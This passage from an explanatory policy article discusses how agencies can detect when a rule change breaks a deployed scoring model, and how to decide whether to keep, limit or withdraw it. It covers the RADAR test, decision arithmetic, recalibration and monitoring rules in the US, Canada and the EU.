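Only after the change of forms does another choice beat the model, by 30 errors a month. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, built a test around this gap, which they call RADAR. They define it as

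gap = average loss from the current decision − average loss from the best available decision

with both averages taken under the new conditions. RADAR has three steps. It works out from the old decision which priorities the decision-makers must have had, uses half of the new data to find the decision that would now serve those priorities best, and uses the other half to measure the gap. Using separate halves matters because the best decision on one set of data always looks a little better there than it really is. An alarm follows only if the gap exceeds a tolerance by more than chance would explain.

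One experiment involved dividing shelf space among clothing, shoes and accessories, using product pictures to represent demand. When only the styles changed and each category's share of demand stayed the same, a test for any change in the pictures raised an alarm in all 50 runs at a high level of change, while RADAR did so in 6% of runs. When the shares changed in a way that barely affected the losses from the current plan, RADAR raised an alarm in 68% of runs, compared with 4% for a test that tracked those losses. The test for any change raised an alarm in 66%, but it couldn't distinguish this harmful change from the harmless change in styles.

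Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to a real decision by Atlanta's police department, which had grouped 78 patrol areas into six zones. The plan took effect in December 2011 and was meant to even out workloads and response times. They checked it at 38 quarterly dates, each time using the previous 52 weeks of data, and limited the total chance of a false alarm to 1%. A standard test for change raised an alarm at every date, which would have been useless to the department. RADAR raised its first alarm in June 2016, when the plan appeared to be more than 20% worse than the best alternative.

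Later events were consistent with that alarm. Differences in workload between zones were about 18% larger in 2017 than in 2016, according to an earlier analysis that Zhu co-wrote. The department replaced the plan in March 2019 and reported that the new one reduced the imbalance by 43%. But the study tested the alarm in hindsight, in one city, and nobody at the department had to act on it. The study also concerned a map of patrol zones, not a predictive model, and the police had response times for every area every week. The county would still need random rechecks to learn what its model misses.

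After a rule change, RADAR's 52-week window mixes old and new conditions for a year, so an agency that knows the date of the change should start a new window then. RADAR also evaluates the current decision using the priorities behind the old one. If the law has changed the policy goal, the agency should enter the new priorities itself. The absence of an alarm proves little, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, because there may be too little data.

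### Comparing the two mistakes

Before acting on an alarm, the county has to consider what else could have caused it. Finding 13 wrong payments among 48 low scorers is about 240 times as likely if the true error rate is 30% as if it is still 10%, but only about 1.3 times as likely as if the rate is 22%, as it was after the penalty ended. So the alarm doesn't show whether the ranking has failed. Checking the high scorers would settle this quickly, because about 62% of their payments would be wrong if the ranking still works and about 15% if it has failed.

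Sometimes an agency has to decide before it has such clear evidence. The county can keep the model, or go back to choosing 200 applications at random, as it did before it bought the model. These are the wrong payments that staff would catch each month:

| | Model still sound | Model broken by the new forms |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 80 | 30 |
| Withdraw it and choose at random | 32 | 54 |

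Withdrawing a sound model means missing 48 errors a month, while keeping a broken one means missing 24. Let p be the probability that the model is broken. Withdrawing it is better on average if

p × 24 > (1 − p) × 48

which means that p must be above two-thirds. At p = 50%, keeping the model catches 55 errors a month on average and withdrawing it catches 43. The county should therefore keep a model that is as likely as not to be broken, because its old procedure was so much worse than a working model.

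The decision depends on how serious each mistake is. A broken model misses errors among wage earners, whose wrong payments were more often too low than too high. If the council counts each of the 24 extra errors as five times as serious as one of the 48, the county should withdraw the model once p exceeds 29%. No statistical test can determine that factor of five, so the council has to choose it and should do so openly.

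By the same arithmetic, a standard 5% test is a poor rule for this decision, because it limits the chance of withdrawing a sound model but doesn't account for the harm of keeping a broken one. A court that uses a score to decide who stays in jail may want to act on much weaker evidence than the county does.

### When more data is worth the wait

Before deciding, the county could run the earlier half-and-half comparison of the model with random selection for a month, then use whichever method found more errors. At p = 50%, staff would catch an average of 49 errors in the trial month, 6 fewer than if they had kept the model for all 200. If the model is broken, the trial has about a 2% chance of missing it. From the next month on, staff would catch about 67 errors a month on average instead of 55, so they would make up for the trial's 6 lost errors within a month.

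| Over 12 months, at p = 50% | Wrong payments caught on average |
|---|---|
| Withdraw at once | 516 |
| Keep the model throughout | 660 |
| One-month trial, then the better method | 783 |

A trial on this scale isn't always worthwhile. If the county has good reason to put p at only 5%, splitting the rechecks would mean 22 more errors in the trial month and about 1.2 fewer a month afterwards, so it would take 19 months to make up the difference. Choosing only 20 of the 200 rechecks at random would be more sensible, and would mean about 5 more errors a month if the model is sound. More data is of no use if no plausible result would change the decision, for example because the law requires the county to withdraw the model.

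Ginart and colleagues express the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise:

L = cQ + R

Here c is the cost of a check, Q is the share of cases checked and R is the average harm from misjudging the model. In one version, R includes only the periods when the agency is wrong about whether accuracy is above the minimum, each weighted by how far accuracy is from that minimum. If the minimum is 70%, mistaking 69% for 71% does little harm. An agency can therefore check less often when a model's accuracy is far above or below the minimum and save its checks for close cases.

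These calculations give an error in March the same weight as an error in December, and assume that somebody can correct both. That is roughly true of an overpayment, but not of an eviction or a month in jail. Where harm is irreversible, an agency should limit the system while it waits for data.

### Ways to limit a system without withdrawing it

An agency usually has choices between full use and none:

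| Measure | When it can work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | The ranking is sound, but too many or too few cases score above the threshold | Useless if the ranking has failed |
| Have staff decide cases in affected groups | The rule affects people whom the software can identify | Takes staff time |
| Recalibrate the scores | The ranking is sound, but the probabilities are wrong | Needs new outcomes, and may clear cases that staff should see |
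| Return to the earlier procedure | The ranking has failed, or nobody can tell | Loses the model's benefits |

Human review of affected groups is often the easiest of these options to defend. If a new rule changes only how the county treats self-employed applicants, who send in 50 applications a month, rechecking them all would take a quarter of the staff's 200 monthly rechecks. The model could go on ranking everyone else. Similarly, if the system is a language-model assistant, staff could answer every question about the new rule while the assistant answers the rest.

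Recalibration can reduce the number of cases that staff examine. Suppose a rule change halves the county's base rate to 8% and leaves the ranking intact. The correction for label shift accurately lowers a score of 40% to 23%. But 23% is below the county's threshold of 30%, so staff would stop rechecking high scorers, and 40 wrong payments that they used to catch would go out each month. To prevent this, the county would have to lower its threshold when it recalibrates.

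*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a model for lung cancer patients. The system either cleared a patient without review or sent the case to a doctor. The researchers corrected its scores to match the base rate in a new group, where about 23% of patients had the outcome the model was supposed to catch. Doctors then had fewer cases to review, partly because the system cleared some patients who had the outcome.

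The system's overall guarantee gave little protection. Under it, the system would rule out the true answer for at most 10% of all patients. If all those mistakes were among the 23% of patients who had the outcome, the system could miss up to 44% of those patients (0.10 / 0.228).

Setting a separate threshold from patients known to have the outcome reduced these misses, but only by sending nearly everyone back to the doctors, because there were too few such patients to set it reliably. Under the method's formula, the system needs at least 9 cases with the outcome before it can clear anyone at a 10% error rate, and at least 99 at a 1% error rate. The patient results come from one set of past patients, but the formula applies to any agency that uses the method. It gives the minimum number of new cases with the outcome to collect before letting software clear cases alone.

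The agency can go back to its earlier procedure only if that procedure still works. Staff who used to choose files by hand may have left, and their old checklist may refer to the old law. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required continuity plans in case a higher-impact system became unavailable. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, left that clause out.

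### Deciding the stopping criteria in advance

An agency should write down what would make it limit or withdraw the system before the new rule takes effect. Once results arrive, the people who bought the system have reasons to explain away bad ones, and its critics have reasons to seize on an unlucky week. The county's criteria might read like this:

- If the running total for low scorers reaches 5, analysts compare the model's rechecks with random ones within a month.
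- If 100 random rechecks find more errors than 100 chosen by the model, staff stop using the scores that day and choose applications at random.
- If staff have finished fewer than 100 random rechecks after three months, they use the scores for only half of their rechecks until they have caught up.
- The head of the benefits office can overrule any of these, but must publish the reasons.

The third criterion matters because a system can otherwise survive simply because nobody has tested it.

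There are good objections to fixed criteria. Nobody can foresee every way a system might fail, and a list of numbers may draw attention away from problems it doesn't cover, such as a new form that leaves a field empty. The numbers also rest on guesses about harm and error rates that may be wrong under the new rule. Results can also look bad for reasons unrelated to the model. Chicago's inspectors didn't cite violations of new requirements on their first visits, so a criterion based on the number of citations might have led the city to stop using a sound model. Staff who dislike a model could also get it withdrawn by recording doubtful cases as its mistakes.

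These objections are a reason to make the criteria a default that a named official can overrule, but not to go without criteria, since a manager who has none must make the same guesses later and under more pressure. The results would be harder to manipulate if auditors checked files without knowing which method was used to select them. The case for fixed criteria rests mainly on reasoning, because none of the studies here compares agencies that set such criteria with agencies that didn't.

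### What governments require

A change in a programme's rules can indirectly trigger duties in the United States, Canada and the European Union, but none of the three explicitly makes such a change, by itself, a reason to re-evaluate an AI system.

For US federal agencies, the main text is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, also known as M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply, and must have a plan for stopping one that performs poorly. The memorandum doesn't bind cities such as Chicago.

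Vought's memorandum requires monitoring that can detect "changes to the context of use or associated data", and a new benefit law is plausibly such a change. But its requirement to plan for reassessment mentions only regular intervals and "significant modifications to an underlying AI system". A law that changes the right answer without changing the software isn't obviously such a modification. The rule on waivers is stricter, because an official who has waived a minimum practice must reconsider the waiver if the conditions or context of use change significantly.

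Canada comes closer to treating a rule change as a reason to reassess a system. Its directive covers federal systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists "changing the population of clients affected" as an example of a significant modification, which requires a new and updated impact assessment. A higher income limit could change that population without anyone editing the software, but a new definition of a correct payment might not change it if the same people apply.

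The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive also requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule and verify that the system complies with programme legislation. The next scheduled check would therefore have to use the new law, but a change in the law doesn't trigger an earlier check. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The 2024 draft still required departments to update an assessment when the system's functionality or scope changed. It added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the system, and to use these records to correct problems. After a rule change, a sudden rise in overrides could be one of the earliest signs of a problem.

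The European Union's AI Act will require agencies that use high-risk systems to monitor their operation and suspend use if they find a serious risk. It will also require providers to monitor performance throughout the system's life. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and the later one covers AI in regulated products.

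Under the Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes into use, and a new one after any "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new benefit law that changes neither the software nor its purpose wouldn't qualify. However, public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and update that assessment when facts in it change, including who is likely to be affected. A benefits agency whose new rule brings in a different group of applicants would have to revise its rights assessment, but this duty alone wouldn't require it to retest the model's accuracy.
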